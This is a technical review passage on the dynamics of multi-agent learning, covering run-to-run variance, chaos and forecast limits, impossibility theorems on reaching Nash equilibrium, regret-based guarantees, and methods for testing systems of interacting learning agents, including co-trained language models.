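The results of independent deep Q-networks can vary widely from run to run in games with more states. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), two agents each guide a frog across a road, and both must arrive for a joint win. With one car on the road, the joint win rate averaged 43.0 per cent over four seeds, but individual seeds ranged from 10.5 to 79.0 per cent. The paper attributes this range to a feedback loop in which one agent learns faster by chance and so changes the problem for the other.

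That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The training runs could have reached different attractors, or they could have been moving towards the same one at different speeds. With only four seeds and a spread this large, even the average is uncertain by tens of percentage points. Freezing one agent and retraining the other would test whether the feedback between them causes the differences.

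*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained competing agents with PPO from ten seeds and tested them against a random opponent after 12,000 episodes. Their win rates ranged from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. The agents from the two weakest seeds were still improving at that point, so the paper attributes their low win rates to slow convergence rather than a worse final policy.

The same paper describes swings in the agents' win rate over the latest 100 games as "co-adaptive oscillation". Some of this variation must be sampling error. If two agents are equally good and neither is learning, their win rate over 100 games has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so swings of 10 points in either direction are not unusual. Swings with a regular period, or policies that return to earlier forms, would be stronger evidence of a learning cycle.

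Cycles in a large system can also come from births and deaths rather than changing policies. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) simulated predators that learned to hunt with deep reinforcement learning. The numbers of predators and prey rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the classical Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology. Learning made this pattern more stable, but births and deaths could have kept the populations cycling even if the policies had settled.

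### Language models trained together

Language models have far more parameters than the agents above and start with behaviour learned from human text, including a tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency survives when models learn by playing each other. They trained several open models in three social dilemmas: an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral action names, a game of dividing items, and a version of that game in which the players exchange messages. Each agent used a standard policy gradient method to maximise its own reward.

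In all three games, average rewards converged to the low level of greedy play, with no sign of the lasting oscillations found in tabular Q-learners. Starting from cooperation was therefore not enough to keep the models in a cooperative basin of attraction, if these learning dynamics had one.

Piche and colleagues got a different outcome by changing the learning rule. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes the opponent's interests into account. Its updates favour actions that also help the opponent when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the opponent when it has done worse. Models trained this way cooperated but punished greedy players. The training also mixed games against the current opponent with games against stored earlier versions, because an agent that trains only against its latest version can lose its ability to beat older ones.

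Two studies of models trained for reasoning tasks found mostly stable learning. In *Co-RL* (2026), models learn from each other's answers instead of from known solutions. Accuracy rose steadily for all four base models, while several methods in which a model rewards itself became unstable. Agreement between two co-trained vision-language models stayed well below 100 per cent, so they did not become identical.

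In *CoMAS* (2025), agents earn rewards from discussing and evaluating each other's solutions. Their average rewards fluctuated in the middle of training and then converged to similar values near 0.5, which the paper presents as a sign of stability. Rewards alone are weak evidence of stability because the reward design is adversarial. When one agent's gain is another's loss, average rewards can stay near the midpoint whether the policies settle or keep cycling, as the policies do in Matching Pennies.

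An oscillation during joint training would not by itself show that the other learners caused it. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that when language-model agents were trained to use tools, the randomness of their policies repeatedly rose sharply and then fell. The pattern appeared across models, tasks and algorithms, and a change to the training objective reduced it. To attribute a similar cycle to interaction between models, researchers would need to compare joint training with a run where only one model learns and the others stay fixed.

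## What can and cannot be predicted

A forecast of chaotic learning is good for a limited number of updates. Suppose an observer knows the starting policies to within an error *d* and can tolerate an error of *D*. If *L* is the largest Lyapunov exponent per update, the forecast lasts about

$$\frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{D}{d}$$

updates. With *L* = 0.05, *d* = 0.001 and *D* = 0.1, that is 92 updates. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast only to about 230, because each tenfold improvement adds the same 46 updates. Halving the exponent would double the forecast. Smaller learning steps do lower the exponent per update, but the agents then also change less per update, so the longer forecast covers no more of their behaviour.

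Sampling noise limits how far ahead learning can be forecast, even when the starting policies are known exactly. If each update adds a random error of about 0.001, the forecast fails within 92 updates. Making that error a thousand times smaller requires batches a million times larger and extends the forecast by about 138 updates.

Theory might still predict where learning ends without following its path. The natural candidate is a Nash equilibrium, but several theorems show why no simple guarantee of reaching one covers every game.

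### Agents that do not know each other's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's update can depend on everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Independent learners know even less than this allows, so they are also uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad type can reach the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They did not assume that agents try to increase their rewards, so the obstacle is missing information rather than a lack of rationality.

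*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) gives an example with three agents in a ring, each of which has two actions and wants to differ from the next agent. An agent gets *a* for playing its first action when the next agent plays its second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if their actions match. It is willing to mix its actions only if the next agent plays its first action with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). Agent 1 follows agent 3 in the ring, so agent 1's equilibrium policy depends on agent 3's payoffs and not on its own. The paper calls such a payoff a hidden parameter that controls the equilibrium.

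If *a* = 1 for all three agents, the equilibrium is at even odds. Suppose that some uncoupled rule always reaches equilibrium.

1. Choose any probability *y* close to one half and change only agent 3's *a*, to *y*/(1 − *y*). At the new equilibrium, agent 1 plays its first action with probability *y*, and the other two stay at even odds. The rule must leave agent 1 at rest there.
2. Agent 1's own payoffs have not changed, so it must also rest at that point in the original game.
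3. This is true for every *y* near one half. In the original game, then, agent 1's speed does not respond to a small change in its own policy, and the matching diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero.

The same argument works for the other two agents, so the diagonal entries add up to zero. The eigenvalues have the same sum. The theorem requires a stable equilibrium where every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which would make that sum negative. The rule therefore fails in the original game.

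The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that use no history beyond the current policies. It does not apply to special families such as two-player zero-sum games, where each agent can infer the other's payoffs from its own. Boltzmann learners also fall outside it because they settle at a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

Extra memory helps learning rules reach equilibrium, but only in some games. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that rules with additional internal variables can stabilise any mixed equilibrium, but that each such rule fails to do so in some game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example with two four-player games that share an equilibrium. A version of the replicator dynamics that anticipates the next change can reach the equilibrium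 in one game but not in the other. In the first game, the agents rotate around the equilibrium, and anticipation can damp the rotation. In the second, a real positive eigenvalue pushes them away from it, and anticipation strengthens the push.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled agents can find an equilibrium if they experiment at random and remember some past play. When a game has an equilibrium in fixed actions, remembering the last two rounds is enough. But the search can be very slow, because the equilibrium depends on the agents' private payoffs, which they can communicate only through play. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with *n* players and two actions each, any uncoupled procedure can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with *n*, even to get within a fixed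 distance of equilibrium.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that in some games, no continuous, deterministic learning rule without memory has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if agents that start there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small errors along the way. Fixed points, cycles and chaotic attractors all consist of such states. The theorem, which appeared in 2023 as *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, holds even if agents know one another's payoffs.

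The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional state space. If no other state were recurrent, every trajectory would approach the loop, and the flow would squeeze the whole state space into a thin tube around it. But no continuous motion can turn the solid state space into a shape with a hole, like the loop, just as nobody can press a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. So at least one recurrent state must lie outside the loop.

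*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that, in every game, a trivial rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. The popular summary that no rule can do this in some games is therefore too strong. However, in the game with the loop, if all the equilibria are fixed points, this rule also has recurrent states that are not equilibria. Small errors can carry the agents along the loop, away from the chosen equilibrium, and they then drift back through these states.

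Such loops are rare, since in almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and the trivial rule then works without side effects. Milionis and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate equilibria and to a range of games around the original one. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the extended theorem allows each agent's payoff to be up to about 0.09 below that of its best reply. This version is also limited, because it excludes only rules whose recurrent states are exactly the full set of approximate equilibria. It doesn't exclude a rule that goes to one exact equilibrium, which is also in that set.

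The trivial rule does not model learning, because the agents would have to know the equilibrium before they started. Biggar and colleagues therefore argue that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if a rule converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps were easy to compute, then finding a Nash equilibrium would also be easy, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof is short for the trivial rule, because one step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and a line is easy to search. The general conjecture remains open, partly because a rule could need exponentially many steps even if each one is easy to compute.

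### Games that imitate computers

Even with a fixed learning rule, the long-run outcome of some games can be extremely hard to predict. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved that replicator learning in a two-player game with suitably chosen payoffs can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system to any precision. They first approximate the target system with polynomial-like equations, then treat each distinct product of variables in those equations as a new variable, which makes all the growth rates linear. A further change of variables turns the result into replicator equations, with roughly one action for every product. To demonstrate this, they built a game in which the agents' policies trace the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped chaotic set from a simple weather model.

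A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras used the same embedding to make replicator learning run computer programs (*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, 2022). The starting policies encode a program and its input, and the trajectory enters a particular region of the state space if and only if the program halts with a particular output. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will halt. So for some games, whether learning will ever enter a given region is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer the question for every starting point. This is a stronger limit than chaos because it remains even if the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting policies are known exactly.

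The proof by Andrade and colleagues does not show that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable. They conclude that it is undecidable because it is a special case of reaching a region, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy to decide, and the regions in their proof represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria.

The proof also requires exact policies, continuous time and possibly an enormous game. Its upper bound on the number of actions is about 10¹⁷, though the true minimum is probably much smaller. For multiplicative weights, Andrade and colleagues could reproduce only computations of limited length, because the algorithm may move further from the replicator equation with every step. It is not known whether discrete-time learning can run arbitrary programs.

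### What the worst cases leave open

These theorems all establish that difficult games exist, but not how common they are. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies simple rules in which agents respond only to the current actions and their own payoffs. With more than a few players, no such rule reaches an equilibrium in fixed actions in every game that has one. But if the number of players is large compared with the number of actions, one such rule succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of those games. This guarantee is for one rule of this type, so it does not mean that Q-learning or policy gradients would succeed equally often.

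Agents that never reach equilibrium can still be predictable. Under the replicator dynamics, the strategies of agents playing Matching Pennies keep cycling around a loop, but a formula gives that loop exactly. It is therefore useful to ask which features of a particular system's behaviour can be predicted from what is known about it.

### Potentials and averages

Predictions are strongest for potential games, where many learning rules are guaranteed to converge to a fixed point if their steps are small enough. This rules out cycles and chaos, but it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach or how long they take.

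In some potential games it is also possible to bound how much worse the outcome is than the optimum. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical routes, and each route takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. At the worst equilibrium both choose at random and take 1.5 minutes on average, whereas they would take 1 minute each on separate routes. Chotibut and colleagues cite general limits for congestion games in which travel time grows linearly with the number of drivers. Total travel time at the worst equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum with a finite number of drivers, and at most 4/3 times with a continuous population. These limits do not apply if the drivers keep overshooting instead of settling at an equilibrium.

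Time averages can be predictable even when the current policies are not, as in zero-sum games and the two-route congestion game. But they leave out how behavior changes over time. An average split of 50–50 is consistent with both steady traffic and most drivers switching routes every day. Averages can also hide the effect of the starting point. For some parameters, Chotibut and colleagues found several attractors in the two-route game with the same average split but different average travel times, so the starting point affects how long drivers spend on the road.

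In other games, the averages may never settle. Shapley showed in 1964 that they can keep cycling under fictitious play. Czechowski and Piliouras obtained a guarantee about rewards that does not require convergence. It covers two-action games in which agents form a ring and the only other agent that affects each agent's payoff is the one before it. Under some further conditions on the payoffs, the agents' total reward, averaged over time, is at least as high as at the worst Nash equilibrium.

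### What low regret guarantees

In any game, if every agent has low average regret, we can predict that the frequencies of joint actions across all rounds form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, even if the policies never settle. An agent's average regret is how much more it could have earned per round by always playing the best fixed action, given what the other agents played. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent could gain by switching to a fixed action. If every agent's average regret is at most δ, the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium to within δ.

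This kind of equilibrium permits many different patterns of play. In the matching game with two agents, if both play A in half the rounds and both play B in the other half, each earns 1 per round. Always playing A would have earned 0.5, so the record qualifies as an equilibrium. It would also qualify if they both played A in any other share of the rounds, including all of them. The prediction therefore doesn't determine how often each action occurs or in what order. The game that traces the Lorenz attractor also has vanishing regret, so even chaotic play is consistent with the prediction.

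The example also shows why averaging each agent's policy separately can mislead. Each agent's average policy is even odds, and two agents choosing independently at those odds would match only half the time.

A stricter version, correlated equilibrium, also requires that no agent could gain by replacing every occurrence of one action with another. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach the set of correlated equilibria in every game but cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium. They half-jokingly call this a conservation law, under which some coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

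The guarantee applies only if the algorithm's regret is small. Boltzmann Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not meet this condition at a temperature of 1. They cooperate 22.7 per cent of the time, and each cooperative choice lowers their payoff by about 1.23, so their regret stays near 0.28 per round. In congestion games, the limits on cost would also apply to agents who never settle if their regret were low, but large populations may take extremely long to reach low regret.

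### Recurrent states instead of equilibria

In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) proposed predicting that play ends up in the chain recurrent states of the learning rule, rather than at a Nash equilibrium. A 1978 theorem by Charles Conley supports this proposal. For any continuous dynamical system on a closed and bounded state space, some function decreases along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent states. Every run therefore approaches this set, whether it ends at a fixed point, in a cycle or in chaos.

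The game and the learning rule determine how much this prediction rules out. Under the replicator dynamics in Matching Pennies, it rules out nothing, because tiny errors can move the agents from one loop to the next and back, which makes every state chain recurrent. With exploration, the only chain recurrent state is the one where both agents choose heads and tails with equal probability. If there are several separate recurrent sets, the theorem does not determine which one a run will reach, or how soon.

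*α-Rank*, a 2019 method for ranking agents, calculates how much time populations spend at each combination of strategies. It assumes that each population uses one strategy at a time and occasionally switches when a rare mutant takes over. In Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to match but prefer different actions, the populations spend half their time at each matching outcome and almost none elsewhere. These shares describe the method's own evolutionary process, whereas two Q-learners in the same game could stay at one of the outcomes for an entire experiment.

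### Fitting equations to observed runs

An observer who does not know the learning rule can try to infer it. Sakos and colleagues search for polynomial equations that match how fast the policies change at a handful of observed moments. Too many equations would fit five observations, so they add constraints. Probabilities must still add up to 1, an action with zero probability cannot become less likely, and interchangeable agents must follow the same rule. The observer can also require agents to move towards higher payoffs. In congestion games with up to hundreds of stable equilibria, the fitted equations predicted which one the agents would reach.

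For chaotic learning, the fitted equations are more useful for describing the attractor than for forecasting a path. A small error in a coefficient makes the forecast diverge from the true path as fast as a small error in the starting point does. The method also assumes that the current policies alone determine the next ones, which is not true of ordinary Q-learners, because their next policies also depend on their value estimates.

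### Testing systems of learning agents

A good result from one agent trained alone is weak evidence of how a group will behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a system can work as intended in isolation and still contribute to significant harm in a network. It describes "phase transitions", in which a gradual change in the connections suddenly alters the whole network's behaviour. A developer might cause one with an update that inadvertently connects a vast number of agents. Networks of AI systems may be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, which would make instabilities harder to diagnose. The evidence for these warnings comes largely from other networks, such as power grids and financial markets, but bifurcations in learning agents are a concrete way such a sudden change can happen.

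*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends simulations, possibly using smaller language models in place of more advanced ones. But a scaled-down test can miss a threshold where behaviour changes. In the matching game, the critical temperature rises with the number of neighbours. At a temperature of 10, ten agents who all play one another and add up their rewards end every run at even odds, but 101 such agents lock into one action or the other. Repeating the ten-agent test would not reveal this. A test should therefore preserve the number of connections per agent and the strength of the agents' reactions, or vary both to find where the behaviour changes.

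Varying starting points and random seeds separately helps show which of them affects the outcome. A tester can run ten starting points with ten seeds each. If the outcome varies between starting points but not between seeds, the system probably has several basins of attraction. If it varies between seeds from the same starting point, noise affects which outcome occurs. Ordinary reseeding of a neural network changes both at once, so it mixes the two effects.

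Parameter sweeps should go in both directions, with each run starting from the final state of the last. Any differences between the two directions, known as hysteresis, then reveal attractors that could be missed if every run began from the same standard state. A sweep can also miss a window of chaos that is narrower than the gap between two tested values. Rudd-Jones and colleagues, who ran such sweeps on deep Q-networks, caution that their method does not yet provide formal guarantees linking an algorithm's design to a particular attractor.

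**Run length** limits what can be concluded from a test that shows no sudden change. Suppose 20 runs of a million rounds each show none. If noise causes such changes at a constant rate, the data are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as one every 6.7 million rounds on average. At that rate, a system deployed for ten million rounds would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one sudden change. The calculation does not cover slow drift, which can make every run collapse at about the same time, as in the metastable cooperation of Q-learners.

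If the tests find chaos, an operator cannot predict the path of the deployed system, however many runs they do. They can still use the runs to estimate how often the system enters harmful states, how bad the worst periods are and how quickly those periods develop. To intervene in time, the operator must also measure the system again before each forecast becomes unreliable, which means at least every 92 updates in the example at the start of this section.
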